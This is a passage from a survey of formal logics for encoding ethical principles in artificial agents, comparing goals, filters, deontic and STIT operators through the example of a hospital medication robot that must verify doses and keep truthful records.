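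A filter on goal-accessible worlds avoids this because it does not restrict beliefs. A filter on intentions alone is less restrictive, since the robot's goals may include histories it would never commit to. However, Rao and Georgeff's strong realism limits this freedom. If every intended future complies with φ, the robot intends inevitable □φ and therefore optional □φ. Under strong realism, it must also have optional □φ as a goal and a belief. Some futures in its goal-accessible worlds can still contain an unverified dose, but the robot cannot have the goal that every future contains one.

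In branching time, a filter also has to remove individual branches, rather than only accept or reject whole trees. The verified tree and the unverified tree each contain at least one branch with a false record, so a filter that required every branch to comply would reject both. Requiring only one compliant branch per tree would exclude nothing.

The pruned trees are sub-worlds, like those Phil the politician gets by ignoring retirement. In that model, Rao and Georgeff assign payoffs only to the paths that remain. If the robot prunes h3, that history never receives a payoff, so the robot will not choose it however much it would benefit the patient. The robot should prune only its goal-accessible trees. If it pruned its belief-accessible trees too, it would believe that it could not break a principle.

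Even after pruning, the robot needs a rule for choosing under uncertainty when it cannot read the log, because giving the dose and recording it truthfully is permitted in one tree and forbidden in the other.

### Obligation as a relation of its own

A fixed set P gives the same verdict everywhere in the model. A more flexible approach treats permission as an accessibility relation, like belief or desire. Let P(w, m) be the set of worlds permitted from world w at moment m, and let O stand for "it is obligatory that":

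O(φ) holds in w at m if and only if φ holds at m in every world in P(w, m).

O(d → v) and O(t) are true when h1, h5 and h7 are the permitted worlds. O(d) is false because the robot gives no dose in h5 or h7, but giving a dose is permitted because it happens in h1. The relation can vary between worlds, so the robot may be uncertain or mistaken about its obligations. For example, if the robot does not know whether a new ward requires verification, O(d → v) can be true in one of its belief-accessible worlds and false in another.

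If at least one world is always permitted, O obeys the same basic axioms as GOAL. This system is called Standard Deontic Logic, where "deontic" refers to obligation and permission. Obligations in it are closed under implication, which produces Ross's paradox. If you ought to post a letter, it follows that you ought to post it or burn it.

In *The Formalization of Practical Reasoning*, Thomason (2016) describes traditional deontic logic as an account of the worlds in which an agent should try to stay. He notes that this is only a small part of practical reasoning, which also involves planning, choosing, committing to actions and carrying them out. An obligation operator therefore needs a link to the agent's other attitudes before it can guide choice. Two such links, or bridge conditions, follow from simple relations between P(w, m) and the set of goal-accessible worlds, G(w, m).

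| Bridge condition | Relation between the sets | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Containment | Every goal-accessible world is permitted | O(φ) → GOAL(φ) |
| Overlap | At least one goal-accessible world is permitted | O(φ) → ¬GOAL(¬φ) |

To derive the containment formula, suppose that O(φ) is true. Then φ holds in every permitted world. Since every goal-accessible world is permitted, φ holds in every goal-accessible world, which is what GOAL(φ) means. The argument has the same form as the one for Cohen and Levesque's realism condition, with permitted worlds in place of belief-accessible ones.

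For overlap, again suppose that O(φ) is true, and take a world that is both permitted and goal-accessible. Because φ holds there, ¬φ does not hold in every goal-accessible world, so the agent does not have ¬φ as a goal. This result has the same form as weak realism.

Containment describes a conscientious agent, which adopts all its obligations as goals. Overlap describes an agent that never aims to break an obligation but may have no goal of keeping one. A robot whose goal-accessible histories are h3 and h7 satisfies overlap, because h7 is permitted. It wants a truthful record but has no goal about the dose, so its goals do not rule out h3. Overlap is therefore too weak for a principle, which has to guide choice.

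Containment causes a problem when an agent cannot have goals that it believes to be false. O(φ) then implies GOAL(φ), which implies ¬BEL(¬φ), so nothing can be obligatory if the agent believes it will not happen. A robot could escape its duty to keep truthful records by believing that its records will be false.

BEL(O(φ)) → GOAL(φ) is a better link for a norm that comes from outside the agent. It requires every goal-accessible world to be permitted from at least one of the agent's belief-accessible worlds. A hospital rule can then apply to a robot that has never heard of it, without shaping the robot's goals. But the conflict with realism remains, because a robot that believes its record will be false cannot also believe that a truthful record is obligatory.

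### The filter of admissibility

Bratman's theory already filters options, but it uses intentions rather than principles. Meyer and colleagues explain that, for Bratman, existing intentions and plans provide a "filter of admissibility" on what an agent considers next. Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988), in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, made this filter part of a design for an artificial agent. They were concerned that the world might change before the agent finished deliberating.

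In their design, one component generates ways of carrying out the agent's plans, and another generates options when the surroundings change. A compatibility filter then checks each option against the agent's existing plans and beliefs. For example, someone who plans to spend all their cash at lunch cannot also plan to buy a book with cash, but they can still plan to buy a book, because they could pay by card. The agent deliberates over the options that pass and adopts the chosen ones as new intentions.

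An option that fails the compatibility check can still reach deliberation through a filter override, a set of conditions under which the agent suspends part of a plan and compares it with the new option. In *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, Cariani gives the example of someone who has booked a trip to New York for a Broadway musical and then learns that a favourite artist is playing in Washington. The override puts the concert back among the options, but the person may still decide to see the musical, so reconsidering an intention is different from revising it.

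The filter and the override save time only if they take less computation than deliberation, so both will make mistakes. Bratman and colleagues call a filter "leaky" if it lets incompatible options through and "clogged" if it blocks compatible ones. They did not specify what should trigger an override. Cariani proposes that an agent should reconsider an intention when an incompatible option is valuable enough in some respect the agent can assess with almost no effort.

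A designer could use the same machinery to screen options against principles, but the aim would be to exclude unacceptable options, whereas screening against intentions mainly saves effort. If a filter based on intentions lets through an option it should block, the agent wastes some deliberation. If a filter based on principles makes the same error, an unverified dose reaches deliberation as an ordinary option, and the robot may choose it because the patient is in pain. If that filter blocks too much, the robot withholds medicine it is allowed to give.

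The override is a bigger problem. Cariani's proposal works for intentions because a very valuable alternative is a good reason to reconsider a plan. But Principle 1 is partly meant to stop the robot from giving unverified medicine when the benefit looks large. If the robot could read the patient's pain score without extra effort and a high score triggered the override, it would reconsider the principle exactly when the benefit looked large. The robot can reasonably use such an override to interrupt its planned round for an urgent patient. For Principle 1, the designer could remove the override or limit it to conditions unrelated to the value of the dose, such as an instruction from an authorised person. Removing it would leave the robot unable to reconsider a principle that turns out to be mistaken.

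Principles also screen options when the agent has no plans. A robot with an empty schedule has no intentions that could conflict with giving a dose, but Principle 1 still applies. The filter should, however, reject as few options as possible. Bratman's filter does not exclude every option that conflicts with what the agent intends and believes, since a new intention can change the beliefs that caused the conflict. Similarly, the robot should reject "give the dose now" but keep "ask the pharmacist to verify the prescription, then give the dose".

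### Obligations, norms and desires before goals

A filter separates permitted options from forbidden ones, but an agent may face conflicting requirements from several sources. *From Desires, Obligations and Norms to Goals* (Dignum, Kinny and Sonenberg, 2002) proposes an agent that represents these sources separately and forms its goals from them. The agent is called a B-DOING agent, after its beliefs, desires, obligations, intentions, norms and goals.

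Desires arise within the agent. Obligations are owed to particular others, usually because of something the agent has done. For example, an agent that orders a book has to pay for it. Norms are more stable and come with membership of a group or organisation. The agent weighs its beliefs, desires, obligations and norms to produce a consistent set of goals, then chooses intentions that serve them.

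Desires, norms and obligations each have their own preference ordering over possible worlds. The ordering for desires is based on how many of the agent's desires a world satisfies, the ordering for norms on social benefit, and the ordering for obligations on the punishment for a violation. The formula N(p | q) states a norm that p should hold when q does. It is true if q with p is preferable to q without p and p holds in all the best worlds where q holds. The best worlds correspond to the permitted set P, but an ordering also ranks the worlds below them, so an agent can distinguish a minor breach from a serious one.

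This framework can also express the containment condition as a norm. Dignum and colleagues use norms of the form N(GOAL(φ) | O(φ)), which require an agent to adopt its obligations as goals. Agents that ignore their obligations can exist under such a norm, though they violate it, whereas the axiom O(φ) → GOAL(φ) rules them out.

The main example is a software agent buying a book for its owner, who can spend at most $50. The agent has ordered a copy from Amazon for $40, won an eBay auction at $35, and promised to buy through a broker called El Cheapo, which has found a copy for $28. Cancelling the Amazon order costs $10, and failing to pay on eBay damages the agent's public reputation. The agent has reason to choose El Cheapo because of its desire to save money, Amazon because of the penalties for breaking its obligations, and eBay because of a norm that puts public commitments first.

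There is no perfect way to combine such orderings. A theorem that Kenneth Arrow proved about combining the preferences of different people also applies to the preferences within one agent. It shows that no general method can have all of a short list of reasonable properties, such as respecting every uncontested preference and not letting a single ordering always decide. Dignum and colleagues consider several compromises:

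- One ordering always takes precedence. A dutiful agent puts obligations first, a social agent puts norms first, and a hedonistic agent puts desires first.
- The agent converts everything to a single numerical scale. This captures how much each consideration matters, but fixed weights cannot adapt to the situation.
- The agent chooses whichever of two options at least two of the three sources prefer.

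The majority rule doesn't determine which seller to choose for the book, because each source favors a different one. It is also unsuitable for principles. Suppose the robot wants to relieve a patient's pain and has promised a nurse that the patient will have the dose by eight, but the dose is unverified and the hospital's norm forbids giving it. Desire and obligation both favor giving the dose and only the norm opposes it, so under the majority rule the robot gives the dose, whereas a social agent would withhold it.

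A filter works like a dominant ordering with only two ranks, permitted and forbidden. The robot could apply it first, then weigh its desires, obligations and norms against each other to choose among the permitted options.

### Norms that depend on what the agent believes

None of these methods settles what the robot should do if it cannot read the log. *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making* (Engesser and Ciabattoni, 2026) addresses such decisions by combining a logic of norms (deontic) with a logic of belief (doxastic). **O**(p | φ) means that p is obligatory if φ holds, and **F**(p | φ) means that p is forbidden if φ holds. The central axioms let an agent derive an actual obligation or prohibition when the condition is true. For example, **F**(p | φ) and φ imply Fp, which means that p is forbidden.

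The logic allows obligations and prohibitions only on simple statements, not on combinations such as d → v. This restriction blocks Ross's paradox and requires Principle 1 to be written as a conditional prohibition, **F**(d | ¬v). Conditions can be complex and can include beliefs. Engesser and Ciabattoni give the example of a self-driving car that may need to move right to let an emergency vehicle pass. One norm forbids moving right if the car believes that a cyclist is there. A stricter norm forbids it if the car cannot rule out a cyclist. A car with no belief either way may move right under the first norm but not under the second.

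**F**(d | BEL(¬v)) forbids the robot from giving a dose it believes is unverified, and **F**(d | ¬BEL(v)) forbids it from giving any dose it does not believe is verified. If the log is unavailable, only the second norm forbids the dose.

The agent chooses between actions by giving each norm a weight and adding up the weights of the norms each action would violate. When its beliefs leave several possibilities open, it compares the actions by their worst cases. Suppose failing to make way for an emergency vehicle has weight 1 and moving right into a cyclist's path has weight 2. If the car knows that an emergency vehicle is coming but not whether a cyclist is there, the worst case is 2 for moving right and 1 for staying put, so it stays put. If there is no cyclist, moving right would have been better.

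The same calculation produces the rule the robot lacked. Suppose giving an unverified dose has weight 2 and withholding a dose has weight 1.

| Decision | Cost if verified | Cost if unverified | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the dose | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Withhold the dose | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The robot withholds the dose. If it instead searched for the best possible history, it would find h1 and give the dose. It would also give the dose if withholding had weight 3, because its principle only carries a weight that other weights can exceed.

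A designer can make the principle behave more like a filter by giving it a weight greater than all the others combined. Because the method ignores probabilities, even a remote possibility that the prescription is unverified would then stop the robot. The logic also allows strict constraints that exclude some decisions outright, but these can refer only to what the agent decides. Principle 2 could be a strict constraint if the robot fully controls its records, but Principle 1 could not, because verification is up to the pharmacist.

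Engesser and Ciabattoni prove that, under certain assumptions, the best decision given the agent's beliefs is also the best given the facts. The main assumptions are that the norms' conditions refer only to the agent's own beliefs, that the agent has settled beliefs about which norms apply, and that those beliefs are correct. They also show how to translate such decision problems efficiently into weighted partial MaxSAT, a standard optimisation problem for which solvers already exist. They have not yet implemented or tested the translation.

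The designer could replace the robot's two norms with **F**(d | ¬BEL(v)) and **O**(d | BEL(v)). A robot that cannot read the log then violates neither norm by withholding the dose, even if the pharmacist verified the prescription. The two standards agree because the norms now concern the robot's belief about verification, but the patient still goes without medicine. The robot could also avoid any obligation to give a dose by never reading the log, so the designer would need to add a norm that requires it to look.

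## Where a goal and a filter lead to different choices

A designer can write a principle as a goal or as a filter, and the agent will make the same choices either way if it considers a single moment, has one set of goal-accessible worlds, and has no goal that conflicts with the principle.

1. If the agent adds φ as a goal, φ must hold in every goal-accessible world. The agent also has to keep its existing goals, so it may remove worlds from G but not add any. The smallest change that achieves this is to remove the worlds in which φ is false.
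2. If a filter acts on G, it removes the worlds in which φ is false.
3. Both methods leave the same worlds. An agent's goals depend only on its goal-accessible worlds, so it ends up with the same goals either way.

After φ is either added as a goal or applied as a filter, the agent has ψ as a goal exactly when it had the goal φ → ψ before. For example, suppose the medication robot's goal-accessible histories are h1 and h3, and in both it gives the dose and files a truthful record. Adding Principle 1 as a goal and filtering by it both remove h3, where the prescription is unverified. Only h1 remains, so verification also becomes a goal of the robot.

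A goal and a filter stop being equivalent when the robot's other goals conflict with the principle. If the goal-accessible histories are h3 and h4, the robot wants to give an unverified dose. Principle 1 is false in both, so no worlds remain under either method, and the robot has to give something up. If the principle is a goal, the robot may give up the principle, for instance because another goal has a higher priority. If the principle is a filter, the robot can only give up its goal of giving the unverified dose.

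The proof also covers only one moment. Over several evenings, a goal lasts only while the agent's commitment strategy maintains it, and under the realism conditions the robot must drop the goal once it believes a breach is inevitable. A filter that screens each evening's options separately still applies the next evening, whatever the robot believes about other breaches.

### One unverified dose against two

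A goal and a filter also lead to different choices when other agents can break the same principle. Suppose a second robot on the ward will give unverified doses to two patients at nine o'clock. Any unverified dose sets off an alarm that brings a pharmacist within the hour. The first robot can stop the second only by giving its own patient an unverified dose at eight.

| Robot's choice | Unverified doses by the robot | Unverified doses by the colleague | Total |
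|---|---|---|---|
| Give the dose | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Withhold the dose | 0 | 2 | 2 |

A robot with the goal of minimising unverified doses on the ward gives one itself, because its colleague will otherwise give two. A filter on the robot's own acts forbids it from giving an unverified dose, so it withholds the dose and its colleague gives two. A filter on outcomes, which permits only histories in which nobody gives an unverified dose, excludes both histories and so gives the robot no guidance.

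The plain GOAL operator cannot express the minimising goal, because a formula is either true or false in a world, while minimising requires a number for each history, such as the payoffs that Rao and Georgeff attach to paths. The robot also cannot have the goal that nobody gives an unverified dose, because it believes that someone will give one in every future.

A designer could relax the outcome filter by permitting a limited number of unverified doses. If the limit is one, the robot must give the dose, and if it is two, the robot may give or withhold it. Whatever the limit, the filter never requires the robot to withhold the dose. Some consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, similarly require only a good enough outcome instead of the best one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* points out that it is unclear how to set the required level without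 being arbitrary.

Wyner, Zurek and Stachura-Zurek (2024), in *Towards a Formalisation of Value-based Actions and Consequentialist Ethics*, develop a filter on outcomes. An agent gives each of its values a weight, which serves as a threshold, and scores each proposition against each value. A proposition passes if it reaches the threshold for every value. In one example, where the thresholds are 1 for the first value and 2 for the second, a proposition with scores of 2 and 1 fails on the second value, while one with scores of 1 and 3 passes. The agent then prefers actions that replace failing propositions with passing ones. The filter assesses the resulting state and assigns no value to the action itself. If "a patient has had an unverified dose" fails, it fails after either of the robot's choices, because the proposition does not specify who gave the dose.

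A goal can also be about the robot's own acts. If the robot minimises only its own unverified doses, it withholds the dose, as the filter requires. But the goal and the filter can lead to different choices again if this goal competes with others. Suppose the robot assigns a weight of 10 to its own unverified dose and a weight of 1 to each of its colleague's, and minimises the total. It withholds the dose if its colleague would then give two, but gives it if its colleague would then give eleven. The filter requires the robot to withhold the dose however many its colleague would give.

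A goal about the robot's own acts can even lead it to break a principle now so that it complies later. Suppose a fault will make the robot give two unverified doses tomorrow, and an unverified dose tonight would bring a technician who repairs it. To minimise its own breaches over both days, the robot must give the dose tonight. A filter on complete histories excludes every history, because the robot breaks the principle in all of them. Only a filter on the present act leads it to withhold tonight's dose. *The Intrapersonal Paradox of Deontology* (2019) considers such conflicts and rejects the view that people may break a constraint to minimise their own violations overall. It proposes constraints relative to a time as well as to an agent. For the robot, this means "I do not give an unverified dose now", applied at each moment.

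### Goals and side constraints

Robert Nozick drew a similar distinction for moral rights in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He treated rights as side constraints, which limit what each person may do in pursuit of any goal. He contrasted this with a "utilitarianism of rights", in which the goal is to minimise violations of rights. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* illustrates the difference with a person, A, who can prevent W from killing three people only by killing B. On Nozick's view, A must not kill B, even though W will then break the same constraint three times.

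*Deontological ethics* (McNaughton and Rawling, 2011) defines constraints as moral restrictions that may require someone not to maximise the good and that do not come from special relationships. Some philosophers regard constraints as absolute, while others think people may override them to avoid a catastrophe. An absolute constraint corresponds to a filter without an override.

Critics find side constraints paradoxical. Hurley (2013), in *Paradox of Deontology*, describes a case with the same numbers as the two robots, in which one person can violate someone's rights to prevent two other people from each committing the same kind of violation. If violations are bad, it seems strange to insist on the outcome with more of them. Samuel Scheffler described the problem as one of rational choice, in which an agent that cares about preventing harm appears to choose the option that prevents less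 of it.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the paradox depends on the assumptions that an act is wrong because of its bad consequences and that the badness of several wrongs adds up. Nozick rejected both. A person may accept some pain now to avoid worse pain later, because the same person suffers the pain and gets the benefit. When one patient receives an unverified dose to protect two others, there is no larger person made up of all three who benefits overall. Nozick concluded that using someone this way fails to respect the fact that each person has a separate life.

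This conclusion needs a further step, because even if benefits to two patients cannot cancel a cost to a third, it does not follow that imposing the cost wrongs the third patient. According to the encyclopedia entry, Nozick's case for this step is suggestive but not compelling. His argument supports a filter for unverified doses, which put a particular patient at risk, but it gives less support to a filter for false records if they harm no particular person.

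Another reply is that constraints are agent-relative. They give each agent a reason not to commit violations itself, without giving everyone a shared reason to reduce the total. This describes the filter accurately but does not explain why anyone should adopt it. *Constraints, you, and your victims* (2023) offers an explanation based on the relation between an agent and its would-be victims. On this view, the robot stands in a different relation to the patient it would dose than to its colleague's patients.

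A filter can also make sense for someone who does want fewer violations. *Moral Complications and Moral Structures* (Nozick, 1968) notes that people may want everyone to always follow a principle, even if they believe it sometimes gives the wrong answer. They may expect people who use their discretion to make more mistakes, or more serious ones, than people who always follow the principle. Predictions about a colleague can easily be wrong. Suppose the colleague gives both doses with probability p and none otherwise. Withholding then leads to 2p unverified doses on average, so the minimising robot gives its dose whenever it believes that p is above one half. If it overestimates p, it may give an unverified dose when withholding would have led to fewer on average. A filter on the robot's own acts does not depend on this estimate.

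Nozick's essay also shows that a designer can rewrite a filter as a goal, so the word "goal" alone does not determine which act the robot chooses. For any theory that divides acts into permissible and impermissible, the designer can define a function f that is 0 for an impermissible act and 1 for any other. Maximising f then gives the same verdicts as the theory. Nozick calls such functions "gimmicky" and considers a maximising theory interesting only if nobody invented its function for the occasion. In the two-doses case, f scores only the act the robot is choosing now, with 0 for giving the dose and 1 for withholding it. If the robot instead added up the scores of its own act and its colleague's two possible acts, giving the dose would score 2 and withholding it 1, and the robot would again minimise violations by giving the dose.

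### Logics of seeing to it that something happens

As a filter, Principle 1 (d → v) covers doses the robot gives directly, but not other ways of bringing about an unverified dose, such as leaving medicine beside a patient with a note. Expressing "I do not bring about φ" for any outcome and any method requires an operator that links an agent to an outcome.

STIT logics have such an operator, and the name stands for "seeing to it that". At each moment, an agent's options divide the possible histories into groups, with one group for each option. Choosing an option narrows the future to one group, but usually not to a single history. In the version that Meyer and colleagues attribute to Brian Chellas, the truth condition is:

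[a stit]φ holds at moment m on history h if and only if φ holds at m on every history in the group that contains h.

An agent therefore sees to it that φ when its choice guarantees φ, whatever other agents do. Options must also be independent, meaning that any combination of choices by different agents at the same moment is possible. One agent can still remove another's later options, as the robot does when it sets off the alarm.

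Let u mean that someone on the ward receives an unverified dose this evening. The two-doses case has three histories, because the colleague could refrain even if the robot is sure that the colleague will not. The robot's options at eight o'clock are {k1}, giving the dose, and {k2, k3}, withholding it.

| History | Robot | Colleague | ¬u | [robot stit]¬u | ¬[robot stit]u |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
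| k1 | gives one | gives none | false | false | false |
| k2 | withholds | gives two | false | false | true |
| k3 | withholds | gives none | true | false | true |

The last three columns represent different principles. The first, ¬u, is the filter on outcomes. It leaves only k3, which the robot cannot secure by itself. The second, [robot stit]¬u, requires the robot to guarantee that nobody receives an unverified dose, and neither of its options does so. The third, ¬[robot stit]u, requires only that the robot's own choice not guarantee such a dose. It rules out k1 and permits k2 and k3, so the robot withholds the dose.

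This result depends on treating the colleague as an agent with a choice. If the colleague were a machine that could not refrain, k3 would disappear and u would hold on every remaining history. In Chellas's logic, agents see to everything that is already settled, so both of the robot's options would break the principle. A stronger operator, deliberative STIT, also requires that φ not be settled, so under it neither option would break the principle and the robot could give the dose.

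A ban on guaranteeing u, an unverified dose, also allows the robot to risk u. Suppose the pharmacist decides whether to verify a prescription at the same moment the robot gives the dose. Giving the dose does not guarantee that it is unverified, so the filter permits it.

STIT can also describe what an agent fails to prevent. Meyer and colleagues report a definition for two agents by Emiliano Lorini and François Schwarzentruber: one agent could have prevented φ if φ is true and the other agent does not see to it that φ. On k2, two unverified doses occur, but at eight o'clock the colleague has not yet seen to it that they occur. The robot could therefore have prevented them, although it did not itself see to it that they occur. The minimising goal counts such failures, but the filter does not, because it applies only to the robot's own acts.

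Caroline Semmling and Heinrich Wansing add belief, desire and intention to Chellas's logic. A robot can then intend that it not see to an unverified dose, which combines INTEND with ¬[robot stit]u. Each attitude has a collection of propositions that the agent believes, desires or intends, instead of a single set of accessible worlds. The agent cannot intend something impossible or intend both φ and ¬φ. But the robot could still intend d, d → v and ¬v, even though no history satisfies all three. Intending Principle 1 stops it from intending the combination d ∧ ¬v, an unverified dose, but not from intending d and ¬v separately. Meyer and colleagues suggest requiring any finite number of intentions to be jointly possible, but say it is unclear how to write this as axioms. They also note that Semmling and Wansing do not study how the attitudes and STIT interact.

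In XSTIT, a later system, a choice takes effect in the next state, and the logic can include a knowledge operator. An agent knowingly sees to it that φ if it knows that its own choice guarantees φ. Under one proposed axiom, an agent cannot know what another agent is choosing at the same moment unless the result of that choice is already settled. If both robots acted at the same moment, the first could believe that its colleague was about to give two doses, but it could not know this while its colleague had a real alternative. The minimising robot would then give an unverified dose because of something it believed but could not know.

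### Testing a maxim instead of an outcome

The same act can serve different purposes, but neither a count of doses nor the STIT operator represents the purpose. *Formalizing Kantian Ethics* (Olson, 2026) presents a logic that evaluates an act together with its purpose. It formalises Immanuel Kant's Formula of the Universal Law, under which people may act only on a maxim that they can also will as a universal law. A maxim has the form "I will do this act for this purpose", which Olson writes as For(act, purpose).

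The test has three steps:

1. The agent wills a world in which everyone with the same kind of purpose performs the same kind of act.
2. The agent also wills to act on its own maxim in that world.
3. The agent checks whether the first two steps produce a contradiction. If they do, acting on the maxim is impermissible.

The contradiction is about whether the act would still work. In Olson's first example, Karli considers falsely promising to repay Jan in order to get money for travel. In the universal version, everyone who wants travel money makes such a promise. Olson adds three background facts: someone else also wants travel money, a promise brings in money only if the other person believes it, and people believe promises to repay only if nobody makes false ones. Karli therefore wills a world in which her promise does not get her the money, but by acting on her maxim she also wills that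 it does.

The third background fact is so strong that Karli's own false promise is enough to stop everyone from believing promises, so the contradiction follows from her maxim without the universal law. Olson acknowledges that real promising survives occasional breaches and plans to add quantifiers such as "few" and "most". The universal law does contribute to a second example, in which Karli would murder another job candidate to get a job and keep it securely. If everyone did this, someone would murder her too, and she would not keep the job. A surgeon who cuts a willing patient to save the patient's life passes the test, because surgery still works when every surgeon does it.

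In a third example, Karli decides never to help anyone so that she has more leisure. If everyone did the same, nobody would help her, and Olson assumes that everyone needs help at some point to stay alive. But Karli has to be alive to will anything. Kantians call this a contradiction in the will and say it creates a duty to help sometimes, while the different kind of contradiction in the promise and murder cases creates strict duties not to perform the act.

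The robot's maxim in the two-doses case could be "I will give an unverified dose so that the ward has at most one tonight." If at least one other agent has the same purpose, the universal law produces at least two unverified doses and defeats that purpose. The maxim is therefore impermissible, even though the act would reduce the number of unverified doses in the actual situation. The verdict can change if the purpose is worded more narrowly, as only that this colleague gives no unverified dose. The robot's act can then still achieve its purpose in the universal world, unless the colleague has a similar purpose and also gives an unverified dose. Olson recognises this weakness, noting that a murder described as destroying "a collection of cells" might pass. Choosing the right description may still take moral judgement, which the logic was meant to make less necessary.

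Olson's logic has rules of proof but no possible-worlds semantics yet, so it cannot directly filter the robot's histories. To use it as a filter, a designer would have to record the robot's purpose in each history as well as its acts, because h3 could be permissible for one purpose and impermissible for another. The robot would also need a way to show that a maxim leads to no contradiction. The system builds on first-order logic, which has no general procedure for this, and Olson's default rule treats any maxim that the robot cannot prove permissible as impermissible.

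## Conflicting and broken principles

Suppose a software fault files the evening's record early, under the wrong patient's name, and the robot cannot change the file. The record is false whatever the robot does at eight o'clock, so only h2, h4, h6 and h8 remain possible. The permitted set P = {h1, h5, h7} contains none of them, so a filter that removes every history outside P removes all four. A robot with no goal-accessible worlds trivially has every formula as a goal, including both giving the dose and withholding it.

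The robot has broken Principle 2, but it can still keep Principle 1. In h4 it also gives an unverified dose, while in h2, h6 and h8 the false record is its only breach. A filter excludes all four histories, so it cannot express this difference.

### Why standard deontic logic gives no guidance

Standard Deontic Logic has a consistency axiom, called D:

O(φ) → ¬O(¬φ)

Under this axiom, nothing is both obligatory and forbidden. Libal and Pascucci (2018) explain in *Automated Reasoning in Normative Detachment Structures with Ideal Conditions* that every world must therefore have at least one ideal alternative, a world in which everyone observes every requirement. If φ and ¬φ were both obligatory in a world, both would have to be true in each of its ideal alternatives. That is impossible, so the world would have no ideal alternatives.

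A designer could apply this logic to the false record by keeping h1, h5 and h7 as the permitted worlds, although the robot can no longer reach them. Axiom D then holds, and O(t) correctly shows that the robot has broken a requirement. But the logic does not rank the four remaining histories. The robot might try to satisfy whichever obligations it still can, but closure under implication produces obligations that it can no longer satisfy together. O(t) implies O(t ∨ (d ∧ ¬v)), which requires either a truthful record or an unverified dose. Since the record is false, the robot can satisfy this obligation only by giving an unverified dose, but it can satisfy O(d → v) only by not giving one.

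The designer could instead permit only histories that are still open. The permitted set is then empty, which violates D, so the logic has no model of the situation. Dropping D allows an empty set, but then every formula is obligatory.

Direct conflicts cause the same trouble. If a doctor orders the robot to give the dose and a nurse orders it to withhold the dose, O(d) and O(¬d) together contradict D. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* points out that without D, a single conflict makes everything both obligatory and forbidden, because O(d) and O(¬d) give O(d ∧ ¬d), and a contradiction implies every formula.

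### Obligations that begin with a breach

A contrary-to-duty obligation applies once an agent has broken another obligation. People who have hurt a friend ought to apologise, and a robot that has filed a false record might have to send the ward a correction notice. Roderick Chisholm showed in 1963 that such obligations are hard to formalise. His example is about a person who ought to help the neighbours, and who ought to tell them so if coming and ought not to if staying away. The person stays away. The robot's version has the same structure, with c for sending a correction notice:

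1. The record ought to be truthful: O(t).
2. It ought to be that if the record is truthful, the robot sends no correction: O(t → ¬c).
3. If the record is not truthful, the robot ought to send a correction: ¬t → O(c).
4. The record is not truthful: ¬t.

A hospital could reasonably assert all four. But the first two give O(¬c), the last two give O(c), and the pair contradicts D.

Moving the obligation operator removes the contradiction but makes one of the four sentences redundant. The English sentences are independent of one another, so a good formalisation should keep them independent. If the third sentence becomes O(¬t → c), it already follows from O(t). So does O(¬t → ¬c), under which the robot ought to conceal its error. If the second sentence instead becomes t → O(¬c), it follows from ¬t alone. This version also implies O(t ∧ c), which means that the robot ought to file a truthful record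 and also send a notice correcting it, a result philosophers call the pragmatic oddity.

José Carmo and Andrew Jones responded in 2002 by distinguishing two kinds of obligation. In their system, the robot ideally ought to file a truthful record and send no correction, but it actually ought to send one. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that it is unclear which kind should guide action. They cannot both guide action, since no world contains both a correction and no correction. The encyclopedia also argues that "ought" has the same sense in both cases and that the two obligations differ only in when they apply.

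Libal and Pascucci make a similar separation in a logic simple enough for an automatic theorem prover. They apply it to a Porto bus company's travel rules. Passengers should ideally have a ticket ready before boarding. Those who don't must buy one immediately after boarding, and anyone who must buy one must pay the exact amount. If a passenger has no ticket, the logic derives an actual obligation to buy one with the exact money, but no actual obligation to have had one ready. Similarly, the robot would have an actual obligation to send the correction, while the truthful record would remain an ideal.

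### Ranking worlds by the principles they break

A ranking of worlds needs only one kind of obligation to represent both the breach and what the agent should do next. Let V(h) be the set of principles that the robot breaks in history h. Once the record is false, the remaining histories have V(h2) = V(h6) = V(h8) = {2} and V(h4) = {1, 2}, so the best are h2, h6 and h8.

Conditional obligations then refer to the best worlds in which the condition holds:

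O(φ | ψ) holds if and only if φ holds in all the best worlds in which ψ holds.

O(d → v | ¬t) is true, because d → v holds in h2, h6 and h8. After a false record, the robot still has reason not to give an unverified dose. If the log shows no verification, only h4 and h8 remain, and the robot should withhold the dose. If the log shows verification, h2 and h6 are equally good, and the goal of treating patients favours h2. Khan and Lespérance's ranked goals lead to the same choices, since Principle 2 becomes inactive while Principle 1 still applies.

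The ranking also solves Chisholm's puzzle. If the robot ought to be truthful, ought to send no correction when its record is truthful, and ought to send one when its record is false, then the best world has a truthful record and no correction. Among worlds with a false record, those with a correction rank higher because they break one requirement instead of two. O(¬c | t) and O(c | ¬t) are both true, and they don't contradict each other because they refer to different sets of worlds.

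The ranking so far doesn't depend on which principles matter most, because h4 contains every breach in the other histories, plus one more. Harder cases require a choice of method. Suppose the robot has a third principle, to give every dose that is due. Tonight's prescription is unverified, and the ward's software accepts a withheld dose only with the entry "patient refused", which would be false. This makes h7 unavailable and leaves three histories.

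| History | What the robot does | Principles broken |
|---|---|---|
| h3 | Gives the unverified dose and records it truthfully | 1 |
| h4 | Gives the unverified dose and falsifies the record | 1, 2 |
| h8 | Withholds the dose and falsely records a refusal | 2, 3 |

Three common methods of ranking disagree about which is best.

| Method | When one history is better than another | Best history |
|---|---|---|
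| Set inclusion | It breaks some of the same principles and no others | h3 and h8, with neither better than the other |
| Number | It breaks fewer principles | h3 |
| Priority (1, then 2, then 3) | It keeps the most important principle on which the two differ | h8 |

Set inclusion, counting and priority all rank h3 above h4. Whenever set inclusion ranks one history above another, counting and priority do too, so set inclusion is the most cautious of the three. Its weakness is that it often leaves two histories unranked.

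Counting always gives an answer, but the answer depends on how the designer writes the list. If the designer splits Principle 1 into separate requirements to verify the medicine, the amount and the patient's name, h3 breaks three principles instead of one and h8 becomes the best history. Priority avoids this problem as long as the new requirements all stay at the top. However, under priority, breaches of lower principles can never add up to outweigh a breach of a higher one, so the robot would falsify any number of records to avoid one unverified dose. The numerical weights that Engesser and Ciabattoni use can reproduce counting if they are equal, or priority if they rise steeply enough with the importance of the principle.

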